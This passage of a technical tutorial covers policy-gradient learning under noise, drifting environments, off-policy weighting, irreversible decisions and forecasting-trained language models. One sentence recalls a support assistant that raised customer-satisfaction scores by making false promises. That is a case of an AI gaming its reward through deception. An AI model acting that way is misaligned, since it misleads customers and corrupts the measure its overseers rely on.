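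They found a similar pattern in simulated robots. When the learner used full returns, most of the variance came from what happened after the action. Generalized advantage estimation reduced this variance enough for a perfect action-dependent baseline to help, but a learned one left about as much variance as a learned ordinary baseline. Both learned baselines were much worse than their perfect versions, so improving the value estimate would have helped more than making the baseline depend on the action.

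Tucker and colleagues then reviewed the published code for three of the earlier methods. The code differed from the papers in small ways that biased the gradient, and these differences explained the reported gains. Using a value network that accounts for the time left in the episode was simpler and performed better than the action-dependent baselines, without adding bias.

Baselines that use later information can reduce the variance caused by events after the action, so these results don't rule out a benefit. But they suggest measuring the variance as well as the final score, as Mao and colleagues did for the two servers, and comparing any new baseline with a well-trained ordinary one.

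## Environments that change during learning

A policy gradient computed from past outcomes is unbiased for the environment that produced them. If the environment has changed since, the gradient can point the wrong way no matter how many outcomes it averages. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) note in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* that data from a past episode can give an unbiased estimate of how another policy would have performed in that episode, but nobody can obtain even one sample from the future.

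Suppose the sound option's success rate falls by 0.1 percentage points per episode while the poor option's rises by the same amount. The two rates are equal after 50 episodes and have swapped after 100. Even with the true value as its baseline, the learner needs 98 episodes for one standard error, and the gap between the options averages almost zero over those episodes.

### How much of the past to use

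To estimate an option's current success rate, a learner can average its last $w$ outcomes. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one outcome, and suppose the true rate changes by at most $c$ per episode. Luck adds $\sigma^2/w$ to the expected squared error. No outcome in the window is more than $w$ episodes old, so drift shifts the average by at most $cw$. The expected squared error is therefore at most

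$$\frac{\sigma^2}{w} + c^2w^2, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\quad w^3 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2c^2}.$$

The table uses $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $c = 0.001$. The last column is the square root of the sum.

| Window | From luck | From drift | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0250 | 0.0001 | 0.158 |
| 50 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.112 |
| 200 | 0.0013 | 0.0400 | 0.203 |

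A window of 50 episodes gives the smallest error bound, but that bound is still nearly as large as the 0.1 gap between the two options. Averaging 200 outcomes gives a larger bound than averaging 10.

The bound somewhat overstates the error, because the average outcome in the window is only about half as old as the oldest. Under steady drift, the best window is 79 episodes and the error is 0.069. But comparing two options is harder than estimating one, since each gets only half the episodes. If their rates drift in opposite directions, the smallest possible error in the estimated gap is about 0.14, more than the gap itself. If the rates rise or fall together, the gap stays the same and old outcomes remain useful for choosing.

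With the best window, the error is proportional to the cube root of $\sigma^2c$, so halving the error requires drift eight times slower. The learner rarely knows $c$, so Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give an algorithm that chooses the window without it. The algorithm compares the latest $r$ outcomes with the latest $2r$ and keeps doubling the window as long as luck could explain the difference. They prove that its error is within a constant factor of the best window's error bound. The algorithm stops only when the difference exceeds four times the allowance for luck, so it can keep stale data for some time.

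A critic faces this tradeoff even in a fixed environment. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) points out that changing the policy can change the values the critic has to predict.

### The best any learner can do

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, derive a limit for all bandit algorithms. They measure the total change $V$ by adding up, over $T$ rounds, the largest change in any option's mean reward from one round to the next. Regret here compares the learner with one that always chooses the option that is best at the time. For a fixed number of options, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee is of order

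$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The proof divides the $T$ rounds into blocks of length $B$. In each block, a randomly chosen option is better than the others by about $1/\sqrt{B}$, a difference too small to detect reliably in $B$ trials. Any learner therefore loses about $\sqrt{B}$ per block, or $T/\sqrt{B}$ over all $T/B$ blocks. The mean rewards change by about $1/\sqrt{B}$ per block, so $V$ is about $T/B^{3/2}$, which means $B$ is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$. Substituting this into the total loss gives the limit.

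The loss per round is the cube root of the average change per round, $V/T$, which matches the window calculation. This loss shrinks towards zero as the learner gains experience in a fixed environment, but not in one that keeps changing at a constant rate.

Besbes and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the limit by restarting from scratch at regular intervals. With two options and an average change of 0.001 per round, it restarts every 112 rounds. They tested it in simulations with two options whose success rates moved in waves, one rising as the other fell. With the total change held at 3, regret grew as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When the total change grew with the square root of $T$, regret grew as $T^{0.92}$, noticeably faster than the predicted $T^{0.83}$.

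### Ways to forget

A sliding window drops every outcome older than a fixed limit. Discounting gradually reduces the weight of old outcomes, for example by multiplying it by 0.98 after each episode. The weighted average is then as noisy as an unweighted average of 99 outcomes, and the typical outcome in it is 50 episodes old. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) proves that windows, discounting and periodic resets can all reach the best possible order of regret.

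*ParetoBandit* (2026) uses discounting to distribute requests among commercial language models, which providers sometimes update without notice. As old results count for less, the estimates for rarely used models become less certain. The algorithm favours uncertain options, so it tends to retry these models, including expensive ones.

Change detection keeps all the data until a test finds a difference between old and new results. This suits rare, abrupt changes, but small changes take many outcomes to confirm. The standard test needs 385 outcomes before a change and 385 after it to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. The policy must also keep trying the option that got worse, and if it does so only 1% of the time, collecting 385 new outcomes takes 38,500 episodes. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) notes that a slow classifier of market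 conditions can keep an unsuitable trading policy in place, while a fast one can switch policies needlessly.

### The price of certainty

An ordinary policy-gradient learner has no explicit window. Its parameters contain the sum of all its past steps, and its steps shrink when the policy is nearly certain. Suppose the two options suddenly swap success rates. The table shows how long a learner with a step size of 1 takes, at its average pace, to return to 50/50, and how many successes it loses on the way.

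| Probability of the former favourite | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to return to 50/50 | 130 | 1,080 | 10,100 |
| Successes lost | 10 | 103 | 1,005 |

While nothing changes, holding the policy at 90% loses 0.01 successes per episode, compared with 0.001 at 99%. The extra randomness produces more successes overall if the options swap more often than about once every 10,000 episodes.

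Many algorithms preserve some randomness with an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, derive a bound on the regret in which each round contributes

$$C_1\frac{\xi}{\lambda} + C_2\lambda,$$

where $\xi$ is how far the best policy has moved, $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The best $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\xi}$, so four times as much drift calls for twice the bonus. The learner can't observe $\xi$, so by default the method uses the critic's prediction errors as a substitute. Wang and colleagues report smaller losses from drift and faster recovery across 12 tasks, although bad luck can also increase prediction errors.

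*Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound for a policy gradient method with a critic. The method divides training into segments of equal length and, at the start of each, resets the policy to choosing uniformly at random and the critic to zero. Its regret grows at most as $\Delta^{1/6}T^{5/6}$, where $\Delta$ is the total change in rewards and transition probabilities. Halving the bound on regret per step requires the environment to change 64 times more slowly, compared with eight times for the bandit limit. The analysis covers policies with a separate entry for every situation and action. The resets would be impractical for a pretrained language model because they would erase its pretraining.

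### Forecasting the next environment

If change follows a trend, the learner can extrapolate it. Chandak and colleagues estimate how a policy would have performed in each past episode, fit a curve to those estimates, and adjust the policy to raise the forecast. Suppose the success rates in three equal periods were as follows, and the learner fits a straight line:

| Option | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Forecast for period 4 |
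|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Poor | 44% | 48% | 52% | 56% |

The sound option has the higher average and still did better in the latest period, but the forecast is higher for the poor one. The forecast gives the three periods weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3, so a better result in the first period lowers an option's forecast. These weights also give the forecast seven times the variance of a plain average.

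Chandak and colleagues tested two versions of the forecasting method on simulated insulin dosing, product recommendations and a moving target. They compared them with a method that learned only from the latest data and one that gave all past data equal weight. In the recommendation task, all the methods did about equally well when nothing changed, but the two comparison methods quickly got worse as change sped up. Noise mattered more in the insulin task, where the simpler forecasting version did no better than equal weighting. The forecasting method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent's actions don't influence the change.

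### A thousand outcomes from one market

Outcomes from the same period often share conditions, such as a rising stock market, and therefore rise and fall together. As with forecasts scored against a single event, the luck they share doesn't average out. If any two of $n$ outcomes have correlation $\rho$, together they carry the information of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 outcomes are therefore worth about 10, and a million are worth no more than 10. Spreading the same number of outcomes over several periods helps a great deal if the periods are independent of one another:

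| Periods | Outcomes in each | Equivalent independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 |

A baseline for each market condition removes the luck that affects all options equally, but it can't show how the options would compare in a market missing from the data. If buying beats waiting throughout a rising market, a policy trained on that market learns to buy, and more trades from the same market make it more likely to buy.

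Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, used data through 2022 to train four algorithms to trade Bitcoin. They chose the settings and final version of each model based on its performance from January 2023 to August 2024, then tested that version on prices from August 2025 to April 2026.

| Strategy | Return in the selection period | Return in the test period |
|---|---|---|
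| Buy and hold | +288.7% | −34.3% |
| Deep Q-learning | +276.7% | −23.2% |
| DDPG (an actor-critic method) | +259.5% | +1.6% |
| PPO | +190.1% | −33.8% |
| Plain policy gradient | +109.3% | −14.5% |

PPO gained some 257,000% in training but did about as badly as buy and hold in the test. This happened even though Neagu and colleagues had rewarded the agents for returns above the market's, which removes much of the market's noise without changing the best policy. A lack of falling prices in training can't be the whole explanation, because the training data included several booms and crashes. Neagu and colleagues point to the selection period, when prices mostly rose and a policy that kept holding Bitcoin looked good. DDPG's success is weak evidence because it comes from a single falling market and the test ignored trading costs.

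Forecasting benchmarks have the same weakness when many questions depend on one event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions about US politics after an evenly matched election. A forecaster who assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and is much more likely to top the ranking than one who gives honest probabilities.

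### When the environment reacts

The weather and the age of a machine's tires change regardless of what the policy has learned, but competitors and customers may change because of it. In an experiment in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a trained agent with a fixed policy competed against one that was still learning. As the learning agent improved, the fixed agent's rewards fell.

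*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies environments in which the policy changes the rewards and transitions. It shows that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining can settle on a *performatively stable* policy, one that is optimal in the environment it creates. But *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) emphasizes that a different policy might earn more reward in the environment it creates than the stable policy earns in its own.

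Suppose option A succeeds with probability $0.8 - 0.4p$, where $p$ is how often the policy chooses it, because competitors copy whatever the agent does often. Option B always succeeds half the time. Small policy-gradient steps increase $p$ as long as A has the higher success rate, so they stop at $p = 0.75$, where both options succeed 50% of the time. The average success rate is

$$p\,(0.8 - 0.4p) + 0.5\,(1-p),$$

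which is highest at $p = 0.375$ and equals 55.6% there. At that point A still succeeds 65% of the time, so the ordinary gradient pushes the policy to use it more. That gradient treats the success rates as fixed and omits the harm that each increase in $p$ does to all other uses of A. More outcomes can't correct the omission. The learner has to try different values of $p$, wait for the competitors to respond, and compare the average results.

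Waiting matters because the environment may respond slowly to a new policy. If the policy jumps from $p = 0.375$ to always choosing A, the success rate may still be 65% at first, but it eventually falls to 40%. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou et al., 2024) models such gradual responses and proposes a retraining method that combines samples from several deployed policies.

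### Current conditions and later tests

When conditions recur, old data can become useful again if the policy's input identifies the current condition. Suppose one option is 10 percentage points better than another in rising markets and 10 points worse in falling ones, and the two markets are equally common. The options are equally good on average, so a policy that can't tell the markets apart has no difference to learn. With an input that identifies the market, the policy can learn a 10-point gap in each and use results from the last falling market when prices fall again, though it still needs enough outcomes from each.

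*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) describes a trading program trained on a steady flow of orders. The program made money when buying and selling were balanced, but lost a lot when one side dominated for long periods. The paper proposes training that accounts for these changing conditions.

Testing on later periods can reveal whether a policy has learned only the conditions of its training data. In a *walk-forward test*, the learner trains on the first three years and is scored on the fourth, then trains on the first four and is scored on the fifth, and so on. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, calls both walk-forward tests and stress tests under different market conditions necessary for credible claims. Neagu and colleagues also recommend walk-forward tests but lacked the time to run them. If results within a year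 are strongly correlated, each test year counts as little more than one independent result. A policy that is no better than its rival would still win three test years in a row 12.5% of the time, and five in a row about 3% of the time.

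## Decisions that cannot be repeated

When a company buys a competitor and the merged firm loses money, the purchase may have been a mistake or a sound decision followed by bad luck. A learner could attempt a math problem eight times and compare the attempts, but the company sees only one outcome. It never sees what would have happened without the purchase, and it may be unable to undo the deal.

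The group baselines used for language models don't work when a decision can be attempted only once. With one rollout in the group, the mean reward equals that rollout's reward, so GRPO always computes an advantage of zero, and RLOO has no other rollouts to average. The baseline has to come from a critic or from other decisions.

### Learning from many single decisions

A learner that makes many different decisions can still improve, even if it makes each one only once. Suppose situations arrive at random, like loan applications at a bank. The policy's average return over all of them is

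$$J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big],$$

and the REINFORCE step, $(r-b)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, is still an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The earlier proof covers each situation separately, and averaging over situations doesn't change it. One outcome per situation is therefore enough, provided the learner chooses at random and knows the probability of each choice. Training then improves the average decision, but nobody can tell from it whether one particular loan was a good idea.

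The bank can also learn from decisions that an earlier policy made, if it recorded the probabilities. Let $\mu(a\mid s)$ be the probability with which the earlier policy chose action $a$, also called the action's *propensity*. *Inverse-propensity weighting* estimates the average return of a new policy $\pi$ from $n$ past decisions as

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i.$$

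In any one situation, the average of a term over the earlier policy's random choice is

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,Q(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),$$

which is the new policy's expected return. Replacing $\pi$ with $\nabla\pi$ in the numerator gives an unbiased gradient. The weights are the same ratios that correct an outdated batch, but here they make up for the missing outcomes of the options not taken. If the earlier policy chose the sound option half the time, for example, each success of that option counts as 2 and every other decision counts as 0. No single decision can have a result of 2, but the average is 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6, the correct success rate.

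The recorded probability of each choice has to reflect everything that influenced both the choice and the result. Suppose half of a firm's cases are easy, with success rates of 80% for the sound option and 70% for the poor one. The other half are hard, with rates of 40% and 30%. Managers choose the sound option in 20% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. In the firm's records, the sound option succeeds 48% of the time and the poor one 62%, because the managers mostly used the sound option where success was unlikely. Weighting each result by the inverse of the correct probability gives the true averages of 60% and 50%. If the firm knows only that managers chose each option half the time overall, every weight is 2, and the estimates stay at 48% and 62%.

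### What the weights cost

To estimate the return of always choosing one option, the method counts its outcome as $r/\mu$ when the earlier policy chose it and as 0 otherwise. The mean square of this quantity is $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[r^2]/\mu^2$, so its variance is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{\mu} - Q^2.$$

For the sound option, the variance is $0.6/\mu - 0.36$. It grows quickly as the propensity $\mu$ falls, because a few heavily weighted outcomes must represent many that were not observed.

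A guess $b$ at the option's average return can reduce the variance. The learner counts every decision as $b$ and adds $(r-b)/\mu$ whenever the earlier policy chose the option. Like a baseline, the guess adds no bias even when it is wrong. If it is exactly right, the variance falls to $0.24/\mu$. The table shows how many decisions the learner needs for a standard error of 5 percentage points. Trying the option every time would take 96 decisions.

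| Propensity of the sound option | Without a guess | With a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 336 | 192 |
| 10% | 2,256 | 960 |
| 1% | 23,856 | 9,600 |

The method fails altogether when the propensity is zero. A lender that rejects every applicant with a credit score below 600 has no repayment data for them. Its records would be the same whether almost all of them would have repaid their loans or almost all would have defaulted. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a new policy would use untried actions in 20% of cases, the records can only narrow its average reward to a range 0.2 wide.

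Narrowing that range takes an assumption or new data. Applicants with a score of 599 probably resemble those with 600, which may justify a slightly lower cutoff but gives little support for lending at 450. The lender could instead approve a random 1% of the applicants it would normally reject. Each of their outcomes would have a weight of 100, and some of the loans would default. Forecasting avoids this problem because knowing an event's outcome is enough to score any forecast of it.

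### The hot stove effect

A learner can create the same gap in its data by giving up on an option too soon. Suppose the sound option succeeds 60% of the time, and the learner drops it for good if the first try fails. This happens 40% of the time, and the learner's estimate then stays at 0%. If the first try succeeds and the learner keeps using the option, its estimate eventually settles at 60%. The average final estimate across many such learners is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 0% = 36%, although no individual result was biased.

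In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) show that repeating successful actions creates a bias against risky and novel alternatives. They call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold stoves too. For example, a learner might choose between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. If it drops any option whose first payoff is below 1, it drops the gamble half the time and never drops the sure payoff, although both pay 1 on average. Similarly, if a new surgical technique works better with practice, a hospital that abandons it after early failures never sees the later results.

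According to Denrell and March, slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias, but it also makes the learner more likely to keep poor options. The trade-off is easy to calculate for the two options if the learner drops an option only when its first few tries all fail:

| Initial failures needed | Sound option dropped | Poor option kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 75% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 87.5% |

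The bias also arises when a learner tries a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to this case. Suppose a learner tries the sound option nine more times after an initial success but only once more after an initial failure. Its estimate of that option's success rate then averages 64% after an initial success and 30% after an initial failure. The overall average is 50.4%, almost exactly the true success rate of the poor option.

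It is less clear how strongly the hot stove effect influences people. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students in Kyoto choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points, and the other paid 4 points with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. The risky button paid more on average (3.2 points), but the students chose it only 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment by other researchers. Fujikawa concludes that the effect is stronger than that experiment suggested. Three students pressed the risky button exactly once, which is consistent with giving up after a single zero. But the published figures don't show what those presses paid, and the difference between the two experiments may have other causes because they involved different people.

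Field evidence can also be interpreted in more than one way. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that managers borrowed and invested less if they had previously worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. These managers may have stopped taking risks before they could learn that risks often pay off, or they may have learned something true about debt.

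Fujikawa points out that showing people the payoff of the option they didn't choose controls for the effect. An investor can look up the price of a stock they decided not to buy, but a company can't find out what profits a merger it rejected would have made.

### One long attempt

A task that allows only one attempt may still contain many smaller decisions, so an agent can learn during the attempt. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) calls this setting *single-life reinforcement learning*. Its example is a robot that has to retrieve an object from a collapsed building. The robot may know the building from before the disaster, but it has to deal with the debris on its own, without a human to put it back at the start.

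A reward that comes only from completing the task arrives too late to help, so the agent needs guidance from prior data. Chen and colleagues propose QWALE, which trains a network to distinguish situations in the prior data from those in the current attempt, giving more weight to prior situations with a high expected return. The agent earns an extra reward for reaching situations that resemble these high-return ones, which helps it recover when it ends up in unfamiliar situations.

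The experiments tested QWALE on four simulated tasks, with 10 runs per task and up to 200,000 steps per run. The prior data came from ordinary training in a version of the task without the new difficulty. The comparison method, fine-tuning, continues that training during the single attempt.

| Task | New difficulty | QWALE successes | Fine-tuning successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a target | New starting position | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
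| Move a point across a plane | Strong side wind | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Run with a two-legged robot | Hurdles | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Close a microwave and a cabinet | Both open at once | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Fine-tuning's total fell from 19 successes to 15 when it was given a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, so a lack of exploration wasn't the main problem. Luck still had a large effect on individual runs. In the wind task, half of the QWALE runs finished within about 1,700 steps, while two hadn't finished after 200,000.

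Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. It can waste time, but it can't destroy the object or fall into a hole. Their results therefore concern tasks without a reset, which is a milder condition than having to make irreversible decisions.

### Learning to undo an action

A robot that has to practise a task repeatedly can learn to reset the scene itself. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to attempt the task and another to return to the starting position. Before the robot carries out an action, the reset policy's critic estimates how likely the robot would be to return afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. A person has to intervene only when several attempts to return have failed.

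In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced these manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward. For a simulated runner near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned a higher reward.

Resetting also provides practice. In a task where a robot has to catch a ball in a cup, a learner without resets stopped practising once it had caught the ball, because holding on to it earned the maximum reward. Unlike the learner with a reset policy, it never learned to catch the ball from below the cup.

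The critic learns from experience which situations allow a return, so it can misjudge an unfamiliar cliff. Eysenbach and colleagues train several critics and can stop the robot if any of them gives a low estimate. This should prevent more accidents, but it may also keep the robot from trying useful actions.

Physical robots have since learned without resets. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025) trained a platform with six flexible legs to balance a sliding puck. It learned in a single session, in as little as 15 minutes, without a simulator or prior data. It did nearly as well after they cut through half of its legs. They also review robots that learned to walk or handle objects without resets, many of which also learned the reverse of their main task.

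The robot could learn this quickly because it received a score for every movement, and 15 commands per second add up to 13,500 in 15 minutes. The engineers had also removed the irreversible mistakes in advance. Walls kept the puck from falling off, and to learn to balance it at any point, the robot had to begin with targets near the centre. Otherwise the puck got stuck in corners, and training didn't become reliable within a day.

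### Mistakes with no way back

When some mistakes are permanent, trial and error can't be safe in general, because an untried action might be excellent or disastrous and the learner can find out only by trying it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most theoretical guarantees for learning algorithms assume every mistake is recoverable. These guarantees require only that the average loss per step approach zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps may satisfy such a guarantee, but if each mistake has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%.

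Plaut and colleagues therefore maximize the product of the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent may also assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one. They study whether the agent can consult the mentor less and less often and still stay about as safe as the mentor.

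In general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help can't reliably avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. A wrong action is only slightly dangerous, because the sections are narrow and the danger has to fall to zero at their edges. But the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked. With a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 32,000 sections, each wrong action adds at most a 1 in 63,000 risk of catastrophe. Even so, an agent that guesses wrong half the time has only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. As the number of steps grows, the agent's chance approaches zero if the share of steps on which it asks also approaches zero.

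The result changes if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's choice. It queries the mentor at random times to improve its predictions, and whenever the situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the predicted action. They prove that the additional risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a query both approach zero.

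These guarantees improve very slowly when situations have many features. With $n$ features, the bound on the share of questions falls roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps with one feature and about 4 trillion times as many with ten. The agent is also only as safe as its mentor, who must be available at every step. The assumption about similar situations fails for a poisonous mushroom that looks almost exactly like an edible one.

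The agent learns only from the mentor's choices, not from outcomes, and doesn't observe how close it came to a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent with one attempt could learn to earn high rewards over a long sequence of irreversible actions while asking for help less and less often.

### Substitutes for repetition

A simulator can repeat a decision thousands of times, which removes luck but leaves the simulator's error. Only the error in the difference between the options matters, since rating both 20 percentage points too high doesn't change which one looks better. Suppose the true success rates are 60% and 50%, and the error in the difference is normally distributed. The simulator rates the worse option higher 16% of the time if the error's standard deviation is 10 percentage points, and 31% of the time if it is 20. The more accurate simulator is as reliable as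 98 real tries. But more simulated runs don't reduce its error, and a learner that relies on it for 1,000 similar decisions may make the same mistake in all of them.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide more data. Training on final results discards this data, because a flight that barely avoids a collision gets the same reward as an uneventful one. Scoring near misses separately requires knowing how often each kind leads to an accident. Suppose one landing procedure leads to 30 near misses a year and another to 15. If one in 1,000 near misses ends in a collision under the first procedure and one in 300 under the second, the second causes more collisions on average, even though it has half as many near misses.

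People can also disagree about what a near miss means, since it shows both that something went wrong and that the safeguards worked. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organizations interpret such rare events. They found that organizations have to balance agreeing on an interpretation against getting it right, and that the methods they use guarantee neither.

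Intermediate measurements can show why a decision turned out as it did. If a new product met its cost and quality targets but failed because the whole market collapsed, the decision to develop it may still have been sound. The company needs other cases to learn how well such measurements predict success, and what it learns may not apply to a new kind of product. A policy rewarded for these measurements may learn to improve them without improving the final result, as the support assistant did when it raised customer satisfaction with false promises.

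Experts can judge a decision by what was known at the time, but knowing the outcome can bias them, as it did the students Baron and Hershey studied. Experts should therefore record their ratings before the result is known. This prevents outcome bias but not the mistakes that experts share, such as a belief that a certain type of merger always works.

When similar decisions recur, real outcomes can correct the predictions of a simulator or an expert. The prediction can serve as the guess $b$ in the weighted estimate above. Suppose a simulator predicts success rates of 45% for the sound option and 50% for the poor one. If the learner sometimes chooses each option at random, the real outcomes on average raise the first estimate to 60% and leave the second at 50%. For a decision unlike any other, the only outcome that could correct the prediction arrives after the choice.

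## Language models trained on the outcomes of real events

Forecasting real events is the best available test of whether a model can learn judgment from noisy, one-time outcomes. Forecasting is easier to learn than decision-making because a forecast normally doesn't affect the event, so one outcome is enough to score every possible forecast. A forecaster can also learn from thousands of unrelated events, since skills such as weighing news reports apply to all of them.

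The same property lets us estimate how much of a result could be luck. The studies below report the Brier loss, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Suppose every event in a set has a true probability of 60%, and one model forecasts 60% while another forecasts 50%. The first model's loss is lower by 0.1², or 0.01, on average. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.098, so it takes about 96 independent questions for the average difference to equal one standard error, and about 750 to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If the forecasts differ by only 5 percentage points, both numbers are about four times as large.

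### A control with random outcomes

A model can get better at forecasting during training without learning from outcomes, for example by picking up facts from the news in its prompts. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used a control to separate such gains from those due to learning from outcomes. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

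Each model made two different forecasts for each of 9,427 yes/no questions. Direct preference optimization then raised the probability of the response whose forecast was closer to the actual outcome, relative to the other response. The control models trained on the same kind of pairs, but with the preferred response chosen at random. The table shows the Brier loss on 2,300 later questions.

| Model | Before training | Random labels | Real outcomes |
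|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion parameters | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

Random labels produced a third of Phi-4's improvement and none of DeepSeek's. The rest appears to come from the outcomes, but what the models learned from them is less clear. The labels show which forecast was closer but not by how much, so they favour overconfidence in the same way as GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The models' forecasts became more extreme. DeepSeek's came within 22 percentage points of the outcome on 33% of questions, up from 23%, and missed by more than 71 points on 8.5%, up from 7.5%.

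Forecasting further from 50% improved the models' results overall, which suggests that they had been too cautious before training. They may also have learned how often Polymarket questions resolve "yes". Models can't learn either of these general adjustments from random labels, so the control can't show whether the improvement came from them or from better judgment about particular events. Moving all of the untrained model's forecasts further from 50% would show how much this change alone can improve the results.

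The differences from the control models are statistically significant (p of about 0.02), but the test treats all 2,300 questions as independent. The questions all resolved within one month, so their outcomes may be correlated. If they carried only as much information as 1,600 independent questions, the differences would no longer be significant by the same test. A test that compared the models question by question might be more sensitive. Turtel and colleagues found the same pattern in both models, so it is less likely to be an accident of training, although the events were the same for both.

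Training on outcomes can also fail. Levy trained models on resolved questions and let them read old versions of Wikipedia articles, but the models ended up answering 50% to every question. He blamed the noise in the outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, he wrote that he had not removed GRPO's division and that this weakens his results on outcome-based training. But the division usually pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so it doesn't obviously explain why these models settled on 50%.

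### A simulated profit

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained the same DeepSeek model with the negative Brier loss as its reward. They used 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 more that a language model generated, mostly from news. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led it to memorize outcomes. The best version used ReMax, a method that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation.

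They took precautions against leaked answers. Every test forecast was dated after the last training outcome, and another model checked the headlines in the prompts for information from the future. They also left out questions that weren't yet due to close, because questions that resolve early tend to be ones where the event has happened. The table shows the results on 1,265 test questions.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
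|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The 95% confidence interval for the ReMax model is 0.178 to 0.203. Its improvement over the untrained model is highly significant, but its lead over o1 is only just significant. Part of that lead may come from combining seven forecasts, which usually improves forecasts even without training. All seven came from one trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

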